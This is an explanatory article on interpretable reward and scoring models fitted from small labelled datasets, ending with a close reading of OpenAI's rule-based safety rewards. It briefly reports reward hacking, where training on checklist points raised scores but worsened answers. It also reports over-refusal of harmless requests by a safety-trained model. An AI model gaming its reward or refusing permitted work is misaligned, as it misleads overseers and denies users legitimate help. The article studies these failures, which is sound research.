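# Small hand-labelled datasets for interpretable reward and scoring models

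## Scoring models, reward models and what it means to inspect one

A scoring model is any function that assigns a text or an action a number meant to represent its quality. AI developers use these scores to rank candidate answers, filter data and check whether a new version of a product is better than the old one. If they use the scores to train another model, the scoring model is a reward model.

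Most reward models are large neural networks that developers fit to hundreds of thousands or millions of comparisons between texts. A smaller family uses a short list of properties written in plain language. A language model checks a text for each property, and simple arithmetic turns the results into a score. People label only a few dozen to a few thousand examples, but carefully. These models are attractive because a person can read much of what they reward and change it by editing a sentence. It is harder to tell where the quality of the scores comes from, because the language model had learned a great deal about good and bad answers before anyone labelled the examples.

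### How a score trains a language model

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. After this phase alone, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model from Meta prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the right name, but then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

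The technique in Lambert's title, usually shortened to RLHF, turns such a model into an assistant in three steps. Developers train it to follow instructions. They collect human judgements about which responses are better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Then the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the goal of this last step as

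maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally a copy from before this step. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that moves too far as training raises its score may produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

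The training algorithm receives only the score, not the reasons for it, so any feature of a response that raises the score becomes more common, including features nobody meant to reward. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and it can happen even when the criteria are readable. In the experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on added-up checklist points raised the scores but made the answers less appropriate than the untrained model's.

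### The conventional design

The raw material of an ordinary reward model is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. To turn such labels into scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each response an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training pushes the scores towards the annotators' choices.

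Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert notes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that the model's predictions also stay the same if the added amount depends only on the prompt. A Bradley-Terry model's scores therefore have a fixed meaning only as a ranking of responses to the same prompt. They do not show that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another.

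The function r is usually a language model with an added linear layer, which takes the network's internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the response and outputs a single number. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight such networks, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs. No single parameter in such a network corresponds to a statement that a person could accept or reject.

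Researchers who want to know what a conventional reward model favours therefore have to probe it from outside, and they often find preferences they don't want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports an 89.5% preference for responses with visible structure and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response, and reports large differences between models with similar training objectives. Some preferences come from the pretrained model rather than the preference labels, so a developer could not find them by checking the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares leading reward models by the pretrained model they were built on. Those built on Llama tend to favour words for agency and authority, while those built on Google's Gemma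 tend to favour words for communion (roughly, warmth and connection with others) and sanctity.

Some reward models are partly interpretable. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model predicts all five ratings. Each output has a named meaning, but the networks that produce them have 70 and 340 billion parameters, and nobody can read how they do it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) splits the network's internal activity into many separate features and computes the score as a weighted sum of the active ones. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activate it. One feature, for instance, responds to calculations and programming and has a small positive weight. This reveals much more than a single score does, but the descriptions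 are a language model's guesses, made after training, about properties that nobody chose.

### Criteria, a grader and a rule for combining verdicts

The alternative is to choose the properties beforehand. A criterion is one readable property that a response is checked for, and a rubric is a set of criteria, usually with points or weights. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe, include criteria such as whether a refusal contains a short apology and whether it criticises the user. A second language model, the grader, decides whether, or how far, a response meets each criterion. A simple rule then combines the verdicts. In the general form that Shan and Shao give,

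r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

where s(c, x, y) is the grader's verdict on criterion c, and w is the weight, the number that fixes how much that criterion adds to the score or takes from it.

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime and the developer wants a brief, civil refusal. An apology has weight +1, a clear statement of refusal +2, and judgmental language −2. The grader returns the probability that each feature is present. For response A the probabilities are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.05, which gives a score of 0.95 + 1.96 − 0.10 = 2.81. Response B also apologises and refuses, but it lectures the user. Its probabilities are 0.90, 0.97 and 0.90, which gives a score of 1.04. The gap is 1.77 points, of which 1.70 come from the judgmental language. As before, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a probability, here an 85% chance that people prefer A. But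 now someone who disagrees with the ranking can see which term in the sum is responsible for it.

A person can inspect the wording of such a model's criteria, its weights, and the grader's verdicts, though these layers are not equally transparent.

A lawyer or a doctor with no knowledge of machine learning can read a criterion, object to it and propose a better one. More specific wording leaves less for the grader to interpret. Mu and colleagues complain that an instruction such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the language model to decide what harm is. "Contains a short apology" leaves it far less to decide. "Judgmental" falls in between, and in practice it means whatever the grader takes it to mean.

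Weights are numbers, so a reader can see their signs and sizes directly. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), designers may set them by hand, fit them to preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adapt them during training. The same paper gives a reason to distrust a written weight: the effective weight also depends on the grader. Suppose apology and civility both have a weight of 1, and the grader is always right about which responses meet them. If its apology score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an apology is present, but its civility score rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the response is civil, then an apology raises the total score four times as much as civility does.

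*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) omits this layer. Its rubrics have no numerical weights, and the grader reads the whole rubric and names the better of two responses. Any trade-off, such as between accuracy and brevity, then takes place inside the grader, where no one can see it.

Verdicts can be checked directly, unlike conventional scores. A reader can see whether a response contains an apology, but can't tell from a reward of 2.3 whether it is mistaken. How the grader reached its verdict stays hidden, because the grader is itself a large neural network. It may well have the same skews as the reward models it replaces, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* finds them in both reward models and language models used as evaluators. Splitting a judgement into narrow questions still gives people more places to catch the grader's errors, if they have reliable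 answers to compare with its verdicts. To provide those answers, developers make a gold set, a small set of examples labelled with special care and used to tune or test the grader.

### What the labels are for

Developers can use human labels in four ways in a model of this kind. The first is to fit the weights. People rate or compare responses, and a statistical procedure estimates the weights that best reproduce their judgements. The second is to tune the grader's prompts, which a developer does by comparing verdicts with labels, studying the mistakes and rewriting the instructions. The third is to help find the criteria, by having a language model examine responses that people liked and disliked and propose properties that would explain the difference. The fourth is to test the finished model. Testing needs a held-out set of examples that were not used for the other three purposes, because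 a prompt revised until it agrees with certain labels will score well on them even if it does poorly on new examples.

A label count is hard to interpret without knowing which of these purposes the labels were used for. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to tune and test the grader's prompts, using 351 for training and 167 for testing. The weights came instead from comparisons that a language model had generated. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoMetrics* that a reward model usually needs thousands of labels. They used about 80 examples both to find criteria and to fit weights. Xie and colleagues used 70 preference pairs only to find criteria.

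| Source | Labelled data | What the labels did |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 70 preference pairs | Finding the criteria |
| Ryan and colleagues | About 80 rated examples | Finding the criteria and fitting weights |
| Mu and colleagues | 518 responses | Tuning and testing the grader's prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | About 10,000 response pairs | Training a large network to predict five ratings |
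| Liu and colleagues | 26 million preference pairs | Training a large network to give one score |

The rows use somewhat different units. A preference pair has one label, whereas Mu and colleagues marked each of their 518 responses as meeting or failing every relevant criterion, making several thousand judgements in total. People supplied only a small part of the 26 million labels at the other end of the table. They checked data only in the first stage, which covered roughly a million pairs, and language models and earlier reward models then did all the labelling and filtering. The conventional design also did well with much less data. In a preliminary run, Liu and colleagues used about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the data, to train a network that outperformed the best previous open reward model, which was about nine times as large.

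Most of the accuracy that Xie and colleagues got with 70 labelled pairs came from the pretrained model that applied their rubric. On RewardBench 2, a public test of how well a scorer picks out the best response, Qwen3-8B got 80.9% right with the rubric and 74.4% without it, so the pairs account for between six and seven points. The network that Liu and colleagues had trained from the same model got 78.2%. Xie and colleagues come close to claiming that 70 good labels can replace 26 million, as the table might suggest, but their result depends on a strong grader. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 43.8% to 45.4% when it used the rubric, while the conventional network that Liu and colleagues built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 84.1%.

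## Why a model with few weights can be fitted from few labels

With x for the grader's verdict on a criterion, the weighted sum for a rubric of k criteria is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k·x_k

Once a developer has chosen the criteria and the grader, they only have to estimate the model's k weights from the labels, and classical statistics shows how many labels that takes.

### Counting weights against labels

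Suppose annotators rate n responses, and each rating equals the true weighted sum plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance s². Ordinary least squares picks the k weights that minimise the total squared difference between scores and ratings. The excess squared error, which is the expected squared difference between the fitted and true scores, averages s²k/n over the rated responses.

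The n ratings form a point in n-dimensional space. As the weights vary, the lists of scores that the formula can produce form a flat k-dimensional surface in that space. Least squares finds the point on the surface nearest to the ratings. The true scores lie on the surface, so only the part of the random error that runs along it moves the fitted scores away from them. The fit removes the error in the other n − k directions. Independent errors have variance s² in every direction, so the expected squared distance between the fitted and true scores is s²k in total, or s²k/n per response.

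With 5 weights and 100 labels, the excess is 5% of the noise variance. With 20 weights and 80 labels, it is 25%. If ratings are typically off by one point, the fitted scores are typically off by about 0.22 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The excess is larger on new responses. For normally distributed inputs, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives it as s²k/(n − k − 1), which raises the two figures to 5.3% and 34%. Mourtada also proves that, whatever the distribution of the inputs, no method can guarantee an excess below s²k/(n − k + 1) for every possible set of true weights. To do better with the same labels, a developer therefore has to assume something about the weights in advance.

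Models of preference pairs use the Bradley-Terry formula instead of least squares, but the ratio of weights to labels matters in much the same way. With k weights and a large number of labels n, the average loss exceeds the best attainable loss by about k/(2n).

This argument does not cover a network with more parameters than labels. When k reaches n, the surface fills the whole space and the fit reproduces every rating, errors included. Beyond that point, infinitely many settings of the weights reproduce the ratings exactly, so the choice among them has to depend on something other than the labels. Pretraining starts the network at a point where it already separates good text from bad, and a short training run keeps it nearby. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and Mourtada notes that its guarantees depend on the size of the best weights and the way the inputs vary, not explicitly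 on the number of weights. Ryan and colleagues restrain their linear score with partial least squares. Having few weights is the easiest of these restraints to inspect, but the networks that Liu and colleagues trained did well without it.

### Equal weights

The strongest assumption about the weights is that they are all equal, which leaves nothing to fit from the labels. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this idea in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes calls a weighted sum an improper linear model if its weights are not optimally fitted but are set by intuition, chosen at random, or made equal. The model with hand-set weights in OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards is a modern example.

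Dawes compared such models with regression and with human judges, using the correlation between prediction and outcome. For the fitted weights, the table gives the correlation on cases not used in the fitting.

| Outcome to predict | People | Predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
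| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in the two small samples and clearly worse in the large one. In the Oregon study, the three weights were fitted on only half the sample, about 55 students. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it beats equal weights on new cases. By that rule, a rubric of 5 criteria needs 75 to 100 labels, and one of 20 criteria needs 300 to 400.

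Equal weights do well because they have no estimation error and a moderately wrong weight reduces accuracy only a little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If the true score is 2X + Y, the equal-weight sum X + Y has a correlation of 0.95 with it. A model fitted to a few dozen noisy labels can easily have a lower correlation with the true score.

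Equal weights do worse than fitted weights when the true weights are very unequal. If only one of ten uncorrelated criteria matters, the equal-weight sum has a correlation of just 0.32 with the truth, while a fit to a decent number of labels would identify the right criterion. A criterion with the wrong sign does more damage, because it pushes the score in the wrong direction. Equal weights also require a common scale. Dawes standardised every variable first, because adding a grade average between 3 and 4 to a test score between 500 and 800 amounts to using the test score alone.

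Studies disagree about how many labels are enough to justify fitting weights by least squares. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, compared methods on samples from large real and synthetic datasets. They recommended equal weights, or weights proportional to each predictor's correlation with the outcome, for almost every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, simulated conditions meant to be more realistic and found that least squares predicted better. Which method predicts better depends on how unequal the true weights are. Nobody knows this beforehand, so a developer does best to try both methods and compare them on held-out labels.

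In another of Dawes's comparisons, researchers fitted a linear model to each Illinois judge's predictions of grades, then used the model in the judge's place. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, and their models' predictions averaged 0.50, apparently because a formula, unlike a person, applies the same policy every time. But weights drawn at random, with only their signs fixed in advance, averaged 0.51, so fitting the weights to the judges' predictions was no better than random weighting. The improvement came from the choice of variables, the direction of each one and consistent addition. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out and coding the relevant information and bad at combining it. This evidence applies only partly to reward models, because the judges were trying to forecast grades, whereas a reward model usually has to predict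 the annotator's preference itself.

### Whole-number points

Doctors have long used scores that a person can add up at the bedside. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Its designers simply chose those numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, developed a method, SLIM, that learns such a scorecard from labelled cases. It searches over small whole numbers, for instance from −10 to 10, for the card that minimises

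share of cases misclassified + C × number of criteria with non-zero points

The constant C is the maximum accuracy the search can trade for dropping one criterion. With C at 0.01, a criterion stays only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. A third, tiny term makes the search choose weights of +1 and +1 over the equivalent +2 and +2. Users can also set hard limits, such as a maximum error rate on the negative cases.

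A scorecard for chatbot replies might give +3 for answering the question, +2 for a sound reason, +1 for brevity and −4 for a false statement. A reply that answers the question and gives a sound reason, but rambles, scores 5. If the developer accepts only replies that score 3 or more, anyone can verify from the four numbers that no reply with a false statement can pass, because even one that meets all three positive criteria scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2.

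Whole numbers also limit how far a card can adapt to accidents in its training data. Ustun and Rudin give a bound for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every allowed card on new cases exceeds its error rate on the N labelled cases by no more than

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

where M is the number of allowed cards. Four criteria and a threshold, each with a value from −5 to 5, allow 161,051 cards. With 200 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 19 percentage points. Twenty criteria and a threshold with values from −10 to 10 push it to 41 points. Even the smaller figure is too loose to certify a scorecard, and it takes 1,000 labels to bring it below 9 points. As a worst-case guarantee it usually overstates the real gap by a wide margin, so its main use is to show how the risk grows with the number of options.

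### Small trees and learned attributes

A weighted sum gives a criterion the same value in every context. A decision tree can make that value depend on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer determines the next question, and the last leads to a leaf that holds a reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees for four simulated control tasks from 600 to 620 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of human effort. When a program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons, agents trained on the trees nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. When 62 people supplied them, the method worked on two tasks and failed on the other two.

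A readable model can show why it fails. In one of the failures, a simulated car that was supposed to drive to a goal sometimes just drove straight ahead. The cause was visible in the tree, which penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line. The car always started facing right, so the goal lay straight ahead in most of the recorded successes, and the tree had learned to treat going straight as part of success. More labels on the same recordings would have led to the same mistake.

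In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) compared trees with neural networks on three flying tasks, using 1,000 computer-generated comparisons and 30 features defined with engineers' help. Their measure is 0 for an agent as good as one trained on the true reward and 1 for an agent that acts at random. The trees, with about 20 leaves, had median results of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, and the networks 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. Cutting the comparisons to a quarter caused no major drop for either. The networks had more than 70,000 weights, so here too a model with far more weights than labels learned well. The readable trees performed slightly worse. The number of leaves also understates how much had to be learned from the labels, because the algorithm used the same comparisons to choose each split from 30 features and many possible thresholds.

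Reinforcement-learning researchers have also used small datasets to learn the criteria themselves. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) trained networks to measure properties such as the step size and softness of a robot's walk. The labels ranked clips of behaviour by these properties, for example by how soft the walk was. About 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two attributes at once. A user could then ask for softer steps and get the desired behaviour within about ten rounds of feedback. On three of the four tasks, a conventional method that learned from overall preferences needed an average of 85 to 162 comparisons when it succeeded. It almost always failed on the fourth.

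The figure of 200 makes the method look somewhat more label-efficient than it is, because a complete ordering of 200 clips contains 19,900 pairwise comparisons and the clips were synthetic, made to vary along the measured attributes. Still, the result supports asking people narrow questions. The network that measured attributes tracked their true strength even for extreme behaviour. Most failures of the better of the two methods came from a second network, which had to turn a combination of target strengths into a reward.

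### Correcting a grader with five numbers

Labels can also adjust a grader that gives sensible ratings on the wrong scale, for example one that awards a 4 where people would give a 3. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, condense the probabilities that the grader assigns to each rating into a single score. They then use human labels to fit a slope and the cut-points at which that score passes from one human rating to the next. This correction is ordinal because it relies on the order of the ratings. On a five-level scale it has five parameters: four cut-points and a slope. An ordinary logistic regression on the five probabilities ignores this order and has at least 20 parameters.

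The experiments used six graders, two public datasets and training sets of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels. Every statistical correction improved on the raw ratings in accuracy, calibration (whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time) and fit to the human labels. The ordinal correction never did worse than the logistic regression and did clearly better on one of the datasets. Putting labelled examples into the grader's prompt worked poorly by comparison. Maia Polo and colleagues also tested a version of their method that ignores the order of the ratings. It performed well too, but they say the ordinal version is often preferable because it is simpler, easier to interpret and has fewer parameters. This makes the ordinal version a reasonable default when labels are few, but doesn't mean it was always more accurate.

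Such a correction stretches and shifts the grader's scale without changing the order of its scores, so if the grader scored the worse of two answers higher, it still will. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example of this limit from predicting which of 231,521 credit card complaints had ended in a payment to the customer. Rescaling the probabilities of a language model with 30 billion parameters fixed its calibration, but the model still predicted worse than a simple logistic model.

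### What the count of weights leaves out

The s²k/n argument applies after the developer has made most of the decisions. It takes the verdicts x as given, though a model with billions of pretrained parameters produces them, and it assumes the criteria were fixed before anyone looked at the labels. But each time a developer rewords a criterion or a prompt to match the labels better, they use the labels to make a choice that k does not count. If the developer also picks the best of 1,000 prompt versions on the same 200 labels, M in the scorecard bound grows a thousandfold, and the bound for the four-criterion card rises from 19 to 23 points. The rise is modest because the formula takes the logarithm of M, but calculating the correction requires a list of the versions tried, and few developers keep one.

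A short formula also cannot account for what its criteria leave out. Sudjianto and Burakov call the resulting error the representation loss, and they work out exactly when a shorter list is still better for normally distributed inputs. Suppose 20 criteria capture everything that matters, and the best formula with only 5 of them has a representation loss of 10% of the noise variance. With 80 labels, the excess error on new responses is 17% of the noise variance for the short formula and 34% for the long one. The two are equal at 171 labels. With 1,000 labels, the long formula's excess error falls to 2%, while the short one's stays just above 10% and will hardly improve with more labels. If none of the five criteria concerns accuracy, a false reply that meets them all will score the same as a true one that does, however many people mark it down.

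## Hand-written rules checked against 518 labelled replies

OpenAI's rule-based reward has about 20 weights for each type of reply, few enough to fit from several hundred human labels. Mu and colleagues instead fitted the weights to machine-made comparisons and used their 518 labelled replies for the grader.

They wanted a reward they could update as the policy changed. Lilian Weng, a co-author who was then OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that staff would discuss the nuances of a policy for so long that "by the end, the policy may have already evolved". Comparisons collected under the old policy then need relabelling, whereas a written rule only needs editing.

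OpenAI had already used a simpler version of this method to train GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 itself classified each reply as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, disallowed content, or a safe answer, and OpenAI turned this classification into an extra reward. The 2024 method replaces the single four-way judgement with many narrow ones.

### From a policy to a number

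The method starts from two documents. A content policy lists the kinds of request that count as unsafe, which in this experiment fall under erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy assigns each kind of request one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a soft refusal, used for self-harm, the model acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining. The third type, comply, covers ordinary requests and those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

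The researchers broke these policies into 21 yes-or-no criteria called propositions. For each one, they wrote a prompt with instructions and a few worked examples, telling the grader model to output only "yes" or "no". They used the probabilities of those two words to calculate the probability that the proposition is true. They chose a grader trained only to be helpful, which was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

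A proposition can have a different role in each response type. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard one. These roles define five classes of reply: ideal, acceptable with minor flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. To get the probability of a class, the method multiplies the probabilities of the propositions attached to it, then rescales the five products so they add up to 1.

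The propositions and the five classes together give 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where each φ is one of these probabilities and R_rm is the score of a conventional reward model. That model learned from comparisons of helpfulness alone, with no unsafe requests among them.

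Take a user who asks how to make a bomb. One of the trained models in the experiments apologised and said it could not help with that request, which the researchers marked as ideal. Another also refused, but went on to contrast the request with things that "doesn't threaten people's safety and lives", and they marked it as judgemental. Suppose the grader gives these probabilities, and only four propositions and three classes matter:

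| | Short refusal | Judgemental refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| States inability to comply | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Judgemental | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Class "ideal" | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Class "unacceptable" | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Class "disallowed" | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the short refusal, the product for "ideal" is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.92, which rises to 0.96 after rescaling. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand, with +1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed. With these weights, the short refusal scores 0.94 and the judgemental one scores 0.04.

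Now suppose the helpfulness model likes the longer, chattier refusal better and scores it 1.8, against 1.2 for the short one. The totals are 2.14 for the short refusal and 1.84 for the other. The order is right, but if the helpfulness model had preferred the longer reply by a full point, it would have been wrong. The weights therefore have to suit the particular reward model they are added to, and the researchers find them by minimising a hinge loss, the average over all comparisons of

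max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

Here the loss is 1 + 1.84 − 2.14 = 0.70. Doubling the weights would widen the lead to 1.20 points and bring the loss to zero. Once the better reply leads by a full point, training on the pair no longer raises the weights, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the lead grows. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should enforce the safety preferences without changing the total more than necessary, so that the ordinary reward model can still judge things like writing style.

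### What people labelled and what they didn't

A language model wrote the 518 replies in the gold set to cover the policy, and researchers marked which propositions were true of each. The set has 268 replies to requests that the model should comply with, 132 to requests that call for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that call for a soft one. To tune a proposition's prompt, a researcher ran it on the gold data, read the mistakes, revised the wording and ran it again, usually several times.

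The weights came from a much larger set of about 6,700 prompts with four replies each. For a request that called for a hard refusal, the language model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one reply that contained the forbidden content. The written rules determined the order of the four, so nobody had to compare them. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes. About 300 prompts per response type, or 1,200 replies, were enough for a low error rate.

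The error rate is the share of comparisons in which a flawed reply outscores the ideal one. On held-out synthetic data, it was 0.3% for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. These figures somewhat understate the error because the researchers used the rule-based reward itself, along with other filters, to check that each generated reply had the intended traits, and resampled those that did not. Replies that the grader misclassified were therefore less likely to get into the test.

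### How accurate the grader was

The choice of grader mattered a lot. Mu and colleagues tried models of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. The other three were trained with roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of the largest model's compute. The table gives each model's accuracy on the gold set, averaged over all 21 propositions and individually for five of them.

| Proposition | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
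|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 21 | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Fully complies | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Prescribes solutions | 54.4% | 45.7% | 53.8% | 86.2% |
| Gently encourages seeking help | 74.6% | 34.5% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| Adds content beyond the refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |

The large grader does worst on the first four propositions. "Fully complies" is hard to judge because deciding whether an answer is complete and accurate requires knowing the subject as well as reading the answer.

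Some of the high figures are weak evidence that a grader can judge replies well. On added content, the smallest grader beats the largest, and the small one is wrong nine times out of ten. Most likely, both gave almost every reply the same answer, one "yes" and the other "no". The pattern is reversed on disallowed content. If that explanation is right, a grader that always answered "no" would be right about 92.5% of the time on disallowed content, and the large grader removes a little over half of the remaining errors. That is a much weaker result than 96.9% suggests, on the proposition that matters most to safety.

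The accuracy figures also include replies that the researchers had used for tuning. The published percentages don't fit the 167 replies set aside for testing. The large grader's 99.6% on threatening language corresponds to 249 correct answers out of 250, and the gold set contains exactly 250 refusals. The test part has only 95 refusals, so a single mistake would lower the figure to 98.9%. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) also describes using one dataset both to tune the prompts and to calculate accuracy. People wrote these prompts by hand, so the overfitting may be slight, but 93.6% is not a held-out result. The printed standard errors are also about what 500 replies would give. Propositions that apply only to soft refusals have fewer than 120 labelled replies each, so their standard errors should be roughly twice as large.

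A poor grader harmed the ranking less than its accuracy would suggest. The extra-small model was right only 44% of the time, but the reward fitted with it still ranked the ideal hard refusal first in 95% of comparisons. The fit uses the grader's probabilities, so a grader that answers "yes" to nearly everything can still help if it gives "yes" a slightly higher probability when that answer is correct. But the name of such a feature is a misleading guide to what it measures. The fitted reward did worse on compliance, where it put a third of comparisons in the wrong order. Language models trained with the smaller graders also refused more safe requests.

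### Safer than no labels, more helpful than human ones

The main experiment trained three large models, the first on helpfulness data alone. The second also had human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third had the rule-based reward and synthetic examples of ideal replies. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

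| Training | Replies with no disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With the rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human data was the safest of the three, but it refused 15% of the harmless requests. An earlier version refused all of them until the researchers repaired its data. F1 weights safety and helpfulness about equally, so a developer who considers a dangerous answer far worse than a needless refusal could conclude from the same table that human labels worked best.

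The model trained with the rule-based reward leads the helpfulness-only model by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two scores, so this test barely separates them. The test also favoured the helpfulness-only model, because 283 of its 353 prompts were safe. The models differed much more clearly on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated as safe 85.7% of replies from the helpfulness-only model, 95.2% from the model trained with the rule-based reward and 98.8% from the model trained with human data. The three models scored about the same on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

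Llama Guard's results are useful because OpenAI's automatic evaluation uses the same propositions that were used to train the model. If the grader mistakes a lecture for a civil refusal, training encourages lectures and the evaluation counts them as civil refusals. Mu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of correlated errors, but reply that the evaluation uses new prompts and none of the fitted weights. It instead converts each probability into a yes or no at a threshold chosen on the gold set. They also ran outside classifiers and human evaluations. The human evaluation is their best answer. The rule-based reward led human data by 5.4 points of F1 in the human evaluation and by 3.3 in the automatic one, so the shared grader does not seem to have inflated its advantage on safety and over-refusal. The only figures for refusal style come from that grader.

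### What the 518 labels were worth

Mu and colleagues also tried training a conventional reward model with the human safety data cut to 518 labelled replies, using a medium-sized model. The table compares the result with other medium-sized runs, all scored by the automatic evaluation. Style is the share of hard refusals without faults.

| Safety training of the medium-sized model | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
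|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| All the human safety data | 85.7 | 93.8% |
| 518 human-labelled replies | 81.5 | 1.2% |
| Rule-based reward, fitted weights | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Rule-based reward, hand-set weights | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Rule-based reward, hand-set weights times ten | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Synthetic ideal replies, no rule-based reward | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| Rule-based reward, no synthetic ideal replies | 92.2 | 61.7% |

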